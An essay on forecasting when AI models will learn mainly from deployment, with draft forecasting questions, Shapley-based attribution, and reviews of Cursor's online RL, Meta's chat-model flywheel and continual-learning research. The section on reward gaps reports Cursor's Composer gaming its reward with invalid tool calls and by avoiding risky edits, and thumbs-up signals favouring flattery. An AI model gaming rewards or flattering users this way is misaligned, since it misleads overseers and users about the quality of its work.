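# Forecasts of when AI will learn mainly from deployment

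## Stating the forecast so that it can be settled

Developers train most AI models before release, and the models then stay the same while people use them. Some forecasters expect that AI will soon learn from deployment, meaning from its use by real users on real tasks after release. Their forecasts often treat two different events as one. In event A, an AI system learns a job from experience as well as a person does. In event B, deployment learning becomes the main driver of capability, meaning that it accounts for more than half of the capability gained across the field in a stated period. Deployment learning is any improvement of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves) from data that its use produces. Event B could happen without event A, because deployment learning could produce most of the field's progress even if models learned jobs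 more slowly than people do.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has described both events. In a post on timelines for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he tried to date event A, the arrival of AI that "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Half a year later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) named continual learning, or training that goes on indefinitely without the loss of earlier skills, as the "main driver of further improvements atop AGI". This is close to event B, but it applies only after AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Patel takes to mean something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The claim leaves open what will drive progress before then.

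Event A could happen without event B if every firm's AI employee learned that firm's work superbly but every contract forbade the developer to train on what it learned. None of that learning would then reach the next model. Even if the lessons were pooled, returns might fall off quickly. Patel himself doubts that the millionth AI consultant would come across something important that the other 999,999 had missed.

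The reverse is also possible. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short post on a personal site, describes a hypothetical developer that collects successful sessions from its coding tool, trains on them and releases a new model every month. The coding agents might become very powerful and still be unable to take over a whole job, because none of them carries its own experience forward. If those sessions supplied more than half of each month's gain, event B would have happened without event A. Under Patel's June post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he expects AI to make up for slow learning with quantity, since a lesson learned once can go to every copy. He also lists practice environments that developers build themselves, so high capability might arrive without either event.

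### A test for event A

Event A calls for a trial in which an employer gives the same job to a group of new human hires and to copies of an AI system. Both groups get the same assignments in the same order, with the same comments from supervisors, and graders score the work without knowing who did it. The organisers then plot the scores against hours worked and compare the two learning curves.

What makes one curve as good as another is less obvious than it looks. Here are some invented results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

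| Worker | Score at the start | Score after 1,000 hours | Points gained | Share of the distance to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hires | 50 | 80 | 30 | 60% |
| System P | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0% |
| System Q | 20 | 68 | 48 | 60% |
| System R | 90 | 96 | 6 | 60% |

System P beats the hires throughout but learns nothing, which was roughly Patel's complaint about the models of mid-2025. System Q learns a great deal but still does worse than the hires. System R gains only six points, but it could have gained at most ten. A threshold on the final score alone would pass P, and a threshold on points gained would pass Q and fail R. It seems better to set two conditions, and only R meets both: the system's final score must be at least as high as the hires', and it must gain at least as large a share of the points available to it as they do.

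The job must also contain something to learn. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its author cares about. A job that any competent newcomer does well on the first day would be a trivial pathway. A better candidate is the job in Patel's December post, in which a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. The answer depends partly on how that laboratory prepares its slides.

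The forecast also needs to define an hour of experience. An AI system may work many times faster than a person, so it is fairer to count the time the human group takes on the same assignments. A thousand copies that merge their lessons every evening gain a thousand days of experience in a day, so either each copy must learn alone or the organisers must add up the hours of all the copies. The developer also can't switch to a newer model halfway through, because improvements made in the laboratory would then be counted as learning on the job. As a check, the organisers can give the last assignments to a fresh copy too. The difference between its score and the experienced copy's measures how much the experienced copy learned from the work.

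Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* offers a helpful precedent for choosing the human comparison group. It turns a loose forecast by the AI company Anthropic into one that can be proved wrong. For engineering tasks, it compares AI with a decent human engineer who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the task at hand. That comparison suits hour zero of a trial of event A but not hour 1,000, because by then the hires should have acquired local knowledge, which is most of what the job teaches.

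Finally, the question must specify whether saved notes and retrieved files count as learning, or only changes to the system's weights. Two systems could produce the same curve by these different means, and bettors would dispute the result if the question left this open.

### The share of progress due to deployment

The quantity to measure for event B is the share of the total capability gain over the period that is due to deployment data. This share is hard to determine because the effect of one source of training depends on the others.

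Take an invented model that gains 14 points on some test in a year. Its developer goes back to last year's model and retrains it in different ways. Lab training alone adds 8 points, deployment data alone adds 2, and both together add 14. Separately the two sources would account for 10 points. The other 4 appear only when the model gets both, and no experiment can show which source they belong to. Dividing them is a matter of convention, and the conventions disagree:

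| Rule | Credit to deployment data | Credit to lab training | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each source adds alone | 2 (14%) | 8 (57%) | 71% |
| What the model loses without it | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) | 129% |
| Shapley value | 4 (29%) | 10 (71%) | 100% |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the points a source adds over all the orders in which the sources could arrive. Deployment data adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, when it raises the score from 8 to 14, so its Shapley value is 4 points.

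Removing a source is the more natural experiment, and it has a practical use because it shows what the developer would lose without its users' data. But the resulting shares sum to 129%, and when shares sum to more than 100%, two sources can both count as the main driver. If the figure for lab training alone were 6 instead of 8, with the rest unchanged, removing deployment data would lower the total by 8 points of 14, or 57%. Removing lab training would still lower it by 86%, so both sources would be the main driver. The Shapley value would credit deployment data with 5 points, or 36%. A forecaster who had predicted event B would therefore be right under one rule and wrong under the other.

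Suppose there are two sources, and deployment data alone adds *d*, lab training alone adds *l* and both together add *t*. The Shapley rule then credits deployment data with (*d* + *t* − *l*)/2, which is more than half of *t* only when *d* is greater than *l*. Under this rule, Event B therefore requires the model to learn more from deployment data alone than from everything else the developer does. This standard is demanding, but at most one source can meet it.

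Sources can also overlap. If lab training alone adds 8 points, deployment data alone adds 6 and both together add only 10, removing deployment data reduces the gain by 20%, but its Shapley value is 40% of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar overlap among improvements to training methods. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the combination would make training 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

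Other experiments show how much the effect of one stage of training depends on another. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, helped most when a model's earlier training had included a few difficult problems. In those models, it raised success on much longer problems by more than 22 points, with success defined as at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. It added little when earlier training had already covered such problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence that the same later training can produce different outcomes, depending on what the first stage made available. According to *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026), how the data for the two stages interact "remains poorly understood".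 These papers deal with lab training, but there is little reason to expect deployment data to behave more simply.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the Shapley value to divide progress between larger scale and better algorithms, because its statistical model was nonlinear and the coefficients gave no simple shares. The shares depended heavily on which two models were compared. Algorithms received about 41% of the credit for the step from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but about 5% for the step from a 2018 model to GPT-2 a year later. For image classification, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found shares between 25% and 71%, depending on the pair of models. A question on event B therefore has to name its first and last model.

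The forecast also has to fix the list of sources. If lab training in the original example is split into two stages, and the 4 extra points appear only when the model gets both stages and deployment data, the Shapley share of deployment data drops from 29% to 24%, though the model hasn't changed. The budget matters too. If a developer that gave up deployment data spent the savings on more lab training and reached 11 points instead of 8, the loss from removal would be 21% instead of 43%.

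Outsiders can rarely run such experiments, so they have to work from published scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a Shapley calculation to divide the variation in 793 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam for AI systems, among scale, shared algorithmic progress and company effects. A similar study of deployment data would require knowing how much of it went into each model. Even so, it would explain differences between models rather than one developer's improvement over a year.

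### Questions already open

Metaculus, a forecasting site whose moderators review each question before publication, appears to have no questions on either event. The closest ones are on Manifold, where users write their own questions and bet play money on them.

The most careful question is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena is a public ranking of AI models. To count, a top-ten model must be available in a version that automatically updates its own weights during or after a user's session and builds on its earlier updates. Retrieved documents and saved conversations do not count. The creator specified the mechanism carefully but set no threshold for how much the model must learn. A chatbot that adjusted its weights every night and learned little more than a user's spelling could meet the criteria while events A and B were both far off.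 The creator also rules out weekly batch training, one of the likelier routes to event B, so event B could happen without meeting the criteria.

The rules also changed after betting began. The Manifold question at first had three criteria. Its creator added two more in January 2026, after noticing that Google already let customers train a small add-on to its Gemini 2.5 models and that the wording did not settle whether this counted. Earlier bets were on a somewhat different event. A sister question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, is more obviously flawed, because its criteria allow until January 1, 2028, a year past the deadline in its title. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against this kind of mismatch.

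Looser wording makes a question harder to settle. For Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, the creator defines the breakthrough as better learning from context, meaning the model's current input. The weight-based question excludes that, so a single advance could settle one question and be irrelevant to the other. The breakthrough must also be "widely accepted as legitimate", but the creator does not say whose acceptance matters. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes an item on a significant advance in continual learning. The item requires a model to remember facts or skills over a long period as a human does. When another user pointed to a benchmark, one trader reasonably asked how high the scores would have to be.

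Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a good check for such cases, the Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if someone who sees the future could say definitely whether its criteria were met. A question about "a significant advance" would fail. The same guidelines normally rule out questions that would take the site's staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Events A and B would both exceed that limit unless somebody else did the work.

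The choice of judge is therefore important and should come first. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet about restaurants that regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, the meanings of "regularly" and "restaurant" were unclear, and the dispute went to an arbiter. The Forecasting Research Institute took more care with Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* The question names a St. Louis Fed study and, as a substitute, a similar study that an expert panel selects.

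### Two draft questions

A question on event A might read as follows.

> *Will an AI system learn white-collar jobs from experience as well as new human hires do, in a trial that ends by December 31, 2030?* Before the question opens, the forecasting site appoints five judges, who publish a list of 50 occupations and draw five by lot. In each occupation, at least 30 qualified people who are new to the employer and 30 copies of one AI system complete the same assignments and get the same written feedback. The assignments amount to 1,000 hours at the human group's pace. Copies may not share what they learn, and the developer may not replace the model. Notes that a copy writes and files that it retrieves count as learning. The organisers register the trial with the judges in advance and report by June 30, 2031. The question resolves YES if, in at least four occupations, the AI group does at least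 as well as the human group on two measures over the last 50 hours of assignments. The first is its average score from blind graders. The second is the share it has closed of the gap between beginners' scores and full marks, with fresh copies providing the beginners' scores for the AI group and newly recruited people providing them for the human group. The question resolves NO if organisers register trials but none passes, or none reports in time. It is void if nobody registers a trial. The judges decide by majority vote.

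A second version could change only the sentence on notes and files. The last provision makes the forecast conditional on a trial taking place. Developers who expect to pass are the most likely to pay for a trial, so the odds of a YES will probably be high. Without the provision, however, a NO might mean only that nobody had run a trial.

For event B:

> *Will deployment data account for more than half of the capability that the leading AI model gains during 2030?* The leading model is the released model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on December 31, 2030. Its gain is measured from the same developer's best released model on January 1. Deployment data are records of real users' work with released models, and any training examples that the developer makes from them. Saved notes and retrieved files do not count, because they leave the weights unchanged. Lab training is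 everything else that the developer changed. The developer measures the gain from each source alone and from both together, at two scales, the larger using at least a tenth of the final model's computing power. When it leaves out one source, it does not spend that source's budget on the other. The question resolves YES if the Shapley share of deployment data exceeds 50% at the larger scale, and NO otherwise. The forecasting site appoints three auditors before the question opens. They inspect the training records and publish their decision by June 30, 2031. If the developer refuses access, the auditors turn to the next developer on the index. If five developers refuse, the question is void.

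The forecast includes a second scale because small experiments can mislead. When Gundlach and colleagues compared two model designs, the newer one was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The auditors get six months because public evidence may lag if a company keeps its strongest systems to itself, a difficulty Redwood Research raised about Anthropic's forecast.

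The most demanding requirement is the run with deployment data alone, which a developer would have little commercial reason to carry out. The run is hard to do without because its result can change the answer. In the invented example, removing deployment data reduced the gain by 43%. If deployment data alone had added 9 points instead of 2, that figure would have been the same, but the Shapley share would have been 54% and the answer would have been YES.

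## How models are trained from deployment and what limits it

Both draft questions depend on how users' work gets into a model's weights. The coding company Cursor has described this process for two products. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent, meaning it takes a request and then reads files, runs commands and changes code by itself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explained how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Six months later, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) did the same for Composer.

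### One update cycle

A Composer cycle begins when Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to users. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor then condenses billions of tokens (word fragments) into rewards, which are numbers that score the model's actions. A training run changes the model's weights to make actions with high rewards more likely. Before release, Cursor checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench. If it finds none, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

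Tab's cycle is shorter, at 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 million arrive during each cycle. Feedback also comes almost at once, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or keeps typing.

Researchers have built similar loops for other people's agents. The system in *CLaaS* (2026) sits behind the chat interface that an agent already uses to call its model. It stores the agent's live runs, trains on them in the background and loads the new weights into the running server.

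### The policy gradient

To change Tab's weights, Cursor uses a policy-gradient method. A "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which in this case is the model itself. The basic formula is:

> ∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

- θ stands for the weights.
- s is the state, here the user's code and the position of the cursor.
- a is the action, either a particular suggestion or no suggestion.
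- π(a | s; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for that action.
- J(θ) is the average reward that the model earns with weights θ.
- ∇, the gradient, gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise the quantity after it fastest.
- E is the average over the states that users bring and the actions that the model takes in them.

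The term ∇ log π(a | s; θ) is the change to the weights that makes action a more likely. The formula multiplies each such change by the action's reward and averages the results. The training program then moves the weights a small step in the direction of that average, without anyone having to work out what the right suggestion would have been.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average. This simplifies to *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%.

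The table below shows one update for an imaginary model with a single weight. A logistic (S-shaped) curve converts the weight into the chance of showing a suggestion, which is currently 50%. At 50%, ∇ log π is +0.5 for showing a suggestion and −0.5 for showing nothing. The push on the weight is that number times the reward.

| Outcome | Reward | Push on the weight | Frequency if users accept 40% | Frequency if users accept 10% |
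|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and accepted | 0.75 | +0.375 | 20% | 5% |
| Shown and rejected | −0.25 | −0.125 | 30% | 45% |
| Not shown | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| **Average push** | | | **+0.0375** | **−0.0375** |

Suggestions become more frequent in the first case and rarer in the second. A single event is a poor guide to the right direction, which emerges only from the average, because even in the first case users reject more suggestions than they accept. Composer's rewards are also noisy, and Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to see any progress.

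The formula averages over actions that the current model takes. After an update, the recorded actions come from an older model, so the estimate is no longer exact. This is why Cursor releases new checkpoints to users quickly. Meta has measured the value of fresh data for the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. When they tested both on users, the model trained on the fresh prompts produced 10.6% more engagement per active user.

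### What Cursor gained

The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same volume of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, most of the improvement must have come from making fewer bad suggestions. That helps programmers, but it means the model improved more at choosing when to make a suggestion than at writing code.

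For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not report how many cycles this took. These figures measure satisfaction and speed, so they are hard to compare with the gains in test scores that laboratories report.

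Cursor has meanwhile expanded its lab training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement over Composer 2 to larger training runs, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the agent deletes a feature from a working program and then rebuilds it, and the program's tests supply the reward. Developers can make such tasks as hard as they like, but they can't set the difficulty of the work users bring.

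### Gaps in the reward

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to exploit two gaps in its reward. The agent works by calling tools, such as one that reads files, and Cursor at first threw away every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the agent made edits, and changed the reward before the rate collapsed.

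Both exploits follow from the arithmetic in the table. Tab gets zero reward for showing nothing, which is better than showing a suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in those cases. Composer likewise received no penalty for a broken call or a question, so it learned to avoid difficult work because either was better than an edit with a negative expected reward.

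Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit serves as a bug report. The argument is reasonable for failures that annoy people but less convincing for flattery, which people may reward.

Meta's experience supports the doubt. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict signals such as a thumbs-up and judged these signals unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model thanked them or wished them good night, so the signal favoured flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT. Users also gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so the signal favoured wordy replies over questions.

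Meta instead relies mainly on trained annotators, who compare alternative replies, many of them to prompts that users wrote in real conversations. These comparisons are used to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which reply people would prefer and scores the chat model's replies during training. This would still count as deployment data under the draft question on event B, although much of the information comes from paid staff rather than users.

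Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly how regularly people used the product) and 19.4% in depth (the amount of use per active user). Some of the gains came from new features such as image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in one version.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Training had led the chat model to produce responses that the reward model could no longer score reliably. Meta now aims for a preference rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

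Reward models also go out of date. A model that Meta trained on data up to mid-November 2024 correctly predicted 54.6% of the preferences in the late-December batch of live chats, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining with the new batch raised this to 66.9%. A developer that relies on such a model has to keep paying for new preference comparisons.

### Late, scarce and mistaken verdicts

Users usually respond to an edit suggested by Cursor's Composer within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects users to return only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be less frequent, but it should be clearer because users will be judging finished work. An agent may also produce hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback, and one mistaken tool call among several hundred barely affects the final reward.

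In training Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed this by adding hints. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist, the training program goes back to that point and inserts a list of the available tools. When the model can see the list, it gives the wrong call a lower probability. The program then trains the model to give the same probabilities without the list. The hint marks where the mistake happened, but a person or program must first notice the mistake and write the hint.

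The feedback may be as little as one bit. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 found out only after a task whether they had reached the right result, much as a support agent learns whether the customer's problem went away. The agents had to learn from this feedback with fixed weights, which rules out catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. Because the weights were fixed, the experiments also don't count as deployment learning.

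Written feedback can carry more information. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) let models play two simple games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without telling them the rules. After each move, the game returned a description, such as that the move had hit a wall. The model wrote down general lessons from a set of games. A fixed copy of the model received these lessons in its input, and the model was trained to match the copy's answers without seeing the lessons itself. The improved model then played again and wrote new lessons. Success rates rose from round to round, and by the third round of Frozen Lake, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, needed about 70% as many tokens per move.

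The method does not need a numerical reward, but it does need immediate and accurate feedback, which few offices provide. It also needs a lot of data. Each round used 1,280 or 6,400 games, and an agent that served one person and completed 30 tasks a day would take about six weeks to complete 1,280 tasks.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied such an agent and asked who should decide which of its attempts it learns from. A small model, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, did 30 tasks a day for a simulated user and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, each covering between two weeks and a year.

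Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the user knows whether the purchase was right. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the attempts from only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge mistook polite resignation for approval. Three of the five lives that used this judge collapsed after training on such reactions on the first night.

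A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, the agent stayed close to the results of a model that learned from the true outcomes in four of its five lives. But this judge accepted few attempts, and by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of self-judging. Strict judging kept the training examples accurate but left few of them, and the agent seems to need many.

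In a second environment, τ²-bench, the customer sees the conversation but not the database behind it. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly there, but 80% of what it passed on were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. These were tiny models with simulated users, and a stronger model might judge its own work better. Reading reactions more accurately would not help, though, because the customers did not know that the agent had failed. Many of the jobs that event A covers would have the same problem. For example, a biologist who accepts a wrong label on a slide may learn of the mistake months later or never.

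### Learning without forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that helps with one can damage another. The usual remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes old examples with the new. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that replay becomes less practical as experience accumulates, because the model has to train again on a growing collection of old examples.

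Researchers tried to confine each change to a small part of the model. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. For each new fact, the training program ranked slots by how heavily the model used them for that fact and how seldom it used them for ordinary text, then changed only the top 500. The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and the researchers tested it on a separate set of general questions. Ordinary training of all the weights cut its score on those questions by 89%. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, cut it by 71%. Changing only the selected memory slots taught the model as much about the new facts and cut the score by 11%.

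Few existing models have such a memory, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models, and again finds little forgetting. Both papers mainly test whether a model can learn facts. A new employee also has to learn skills, and it is less clear that a skill would fit into a few hundred slots.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) covers skills as well as facts. Its method relies on the fact that a model often does better when shown an example. On one set of tool-use problems, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% alone and 100% when it saw an expert's demonstration for each problem. In training, the model with the demonstration serves as the teacher. The same model without the demonstration writes its own answer, and the training program moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the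 teacher and student are the same model, matching the teacher requires smaller changes than imitating the expert would.

Shenfeld and colleagues used their method to train one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. The model learned each skill without losing the others, while a model that imitated the experts directly got worse at each skill once it moved on to the next. The method also worked for teaching facts. A model trained on articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained by direct imitation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid, the scores were 98% and 80%.

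Training took about four times as long. The benefit grew with model size because it depends on how well the model learns from its context. The method did worse than imitation at 3 billion weights but beat it by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion, which is encouraging for much larger models. But somebody has to supply the expert demonstrations, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy material such as user conversations to future work.

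Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a close relative of the method in which the teacher sees feedback on an attempt, has produced conflicting results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper by SDPO's developers, reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same question and rewards those that beat the group's average. The developers trained on one coding benchmark and then tested on three unrelated ones.

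Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. In the first stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher raised the mathematics score from 33% to 56%, while GRPO reached 45%. By the end of the fourth stage, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before training. When the teacher instead moved slightly towards the student at each step, errors passed back and forth between them, and the model scored close to zero after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above its starting point in every category.

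The two findings are compatible, because Wang and colleagues also found SDPO strong on a single subject. But months of deployment are more like their sequence, so their result seems the better guide here. GRPO is hard to use in deployment, though, because it needs several attempts at the same task and a live user normally sees only one. Meta avoids this by having its reward model score several replies to a recorded prompt, but that brings back the weakness that spoiled version 12.

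Google researchers have tried to reduce forgetting by changing the network itself. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, and compares its "continuum memory system", whose parts update at different rates, with ordinary layers. Slow parts could hold old skills while fast ones take in new material. This does not determine which experiences the network should learn from.

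How much forgetting a developer can accept depends on the product. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks give a network's limited capacity as a reason to devote all of it to one job. Meta accepted some losses too. Its seventh version scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the model it started from. That version predates the public launch, so the loss came from specialising in social chat rather than from training on users' data. A developer of general models would find a loss of that size hard to justify.

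Loss of plasticity is a separate problem. After long training, a network may become worse at learning new things, even if it remembers old ones. To detect this, researchers would have to give the same new task to a much-updated model and a fresh copy and compare how fast they learn. Three or four subjects in a row are probably too few to reveal a slow decline. Kongsilp's year-long lives were long enough, but their decline had other possible causes, including bad lessons. Loss of plasticity matters more for event A than for event B, because a developer that pools its data can start again from a fresh model, while a worker with years of local experience would have to relearn the job.

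### Separate models for separate customers

Cursor sends the same Composer update to everyone. An AI worker that learned each firm's habits would have to differ between firms, and Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Giving each customer a full copy of the model would be expensive. Composer 2.5 has about a trillion weights, which take up a terabyte at one byte each, so copies for 10,000 customers would fill 10,000 terabytes. Running the copies would probably cost more than storing them, because a server normally processes many customers' requests together with one set of weights, and it can't do that if each customer has a different set.

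Adapters are the obvious compromise. Kongsilp used one for each simulated user and left the underlying model unchanged. An adapter a thousandth the size of Composer 2.5 would take up a gigabyte, and many customers could share the main model. But Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adapters forgot less than full training but also learned less, and in their own trivia experiment an adapter still seriously damaged older knowledge. Nobody knows yet whether an adapter could hold what an employee learns in 1,000 hours.

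Separate weights help with privacy. If the model trains on the customer's own device, as Kongsilp proposes, the conversations never leave it. In the method of Dong and colleagues, training happens on the developer's servers, using records of what the model did for the user. Meta also trains centrally, but first uses fixed rules and models to remove conversations or details that could identify someone. Such filters are suited to names and telephone numbers, but a firm's pricing strategy contains neither. A shared model that had learned the strategy might reveal it to a competitor. The surest protection is to keep what the model learns from each customer separate, but then that learning cannot contribute to event B.

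The remaining limit is the time available for testing. Meta's versions had to pass automatic checks and a review by red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. This is manageable with about one release a month, but a five-hour cycle allows almost five releases a day, and no team of people could examine each one in the same depth. Cursor relies on automatic tests before release and on monitoring afterwards. The monitoring caught the fall in Composer's edits.

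Frequent releases also allow small losses to add up. Suppose a test can't detect a drop of less than 0.1 points, and every release loses slightly less than that. A developer that releases five checkpoints a day and compares each only with the one before could miss a loss of almost 15 points in a month. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed older version would catch this, provided the test covers the affected ability.

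If the weights on each device change every night, the developer can't run the tests without access to the devices. The developer could ship a fixed set of tests with the model and have the device restore the previous day's adapter whenever a new one fails them. This would probably have caught Kongsilp's first-night collapses, which were large and sudden. A customer's agent that slowly became more willing to cut corners would be harder to catch, especially if the customer kept thanking it.

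## Estimates from people at AI companies

Some current and former heads of AI laboratories expect developers to overcome these limits within a few years. Most of their forecasts concern event A or something like it. Only David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, come close to predicting event B, in an essay that gives no date.

| Forecaster | When | Claim | Event |
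|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver and Richard Sutton | April 2025 | Experience will become the main source of improvement, and the change is "imminent" | Close to B |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | October 2025 | Agents will need about a decade to work like employees | Partly A |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away | A |
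| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | By early February 2026 | Continual learning will be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Unclear |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2026 | Models will one day learn new skills faster than people | A |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | An AI video editor will match a human one after six months on the job, with a 50% chance within one to three years | A |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI will arrive in two to three years | A, by implication |

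### Dates for learning on the job

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the most specific estimate. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI video editor that had worked with him for six months as with a human one. Amodei guessed one to two years, or maybe one to three, and called this a 50/50 hunch. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at 95% or more.

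Amodei's route to this point does not require changing the weights. An AI that could control a computer would read the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, question Patel and his staff, and then do the job. Amodei sees unreliable computer use as one of the main obstacles. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. An AI that worked this way could satisfy the draft question on event A, which counts notes and retrieved files as learning, but it would not contribute to event B.

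It is less clear that a model could hold six months of experience in its context. Amodei reckons that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. If they amount to one working week, six months would take about 26 million tokens. Patel pointed out that context lengths had barely grown for about two years and that users notice a drop in quality with very long inputs. Amodei replied that these were engineering problems of training on longer inputs and finding the memory to serve them. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel said that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes of memory per token. At that rate, 26 million tokens would take more than 8 terabytes for one user, about eight times as much as Composer 2.5's weights. Newer models may need less memory per token, but they would have to need far less to make a six-month context practical.

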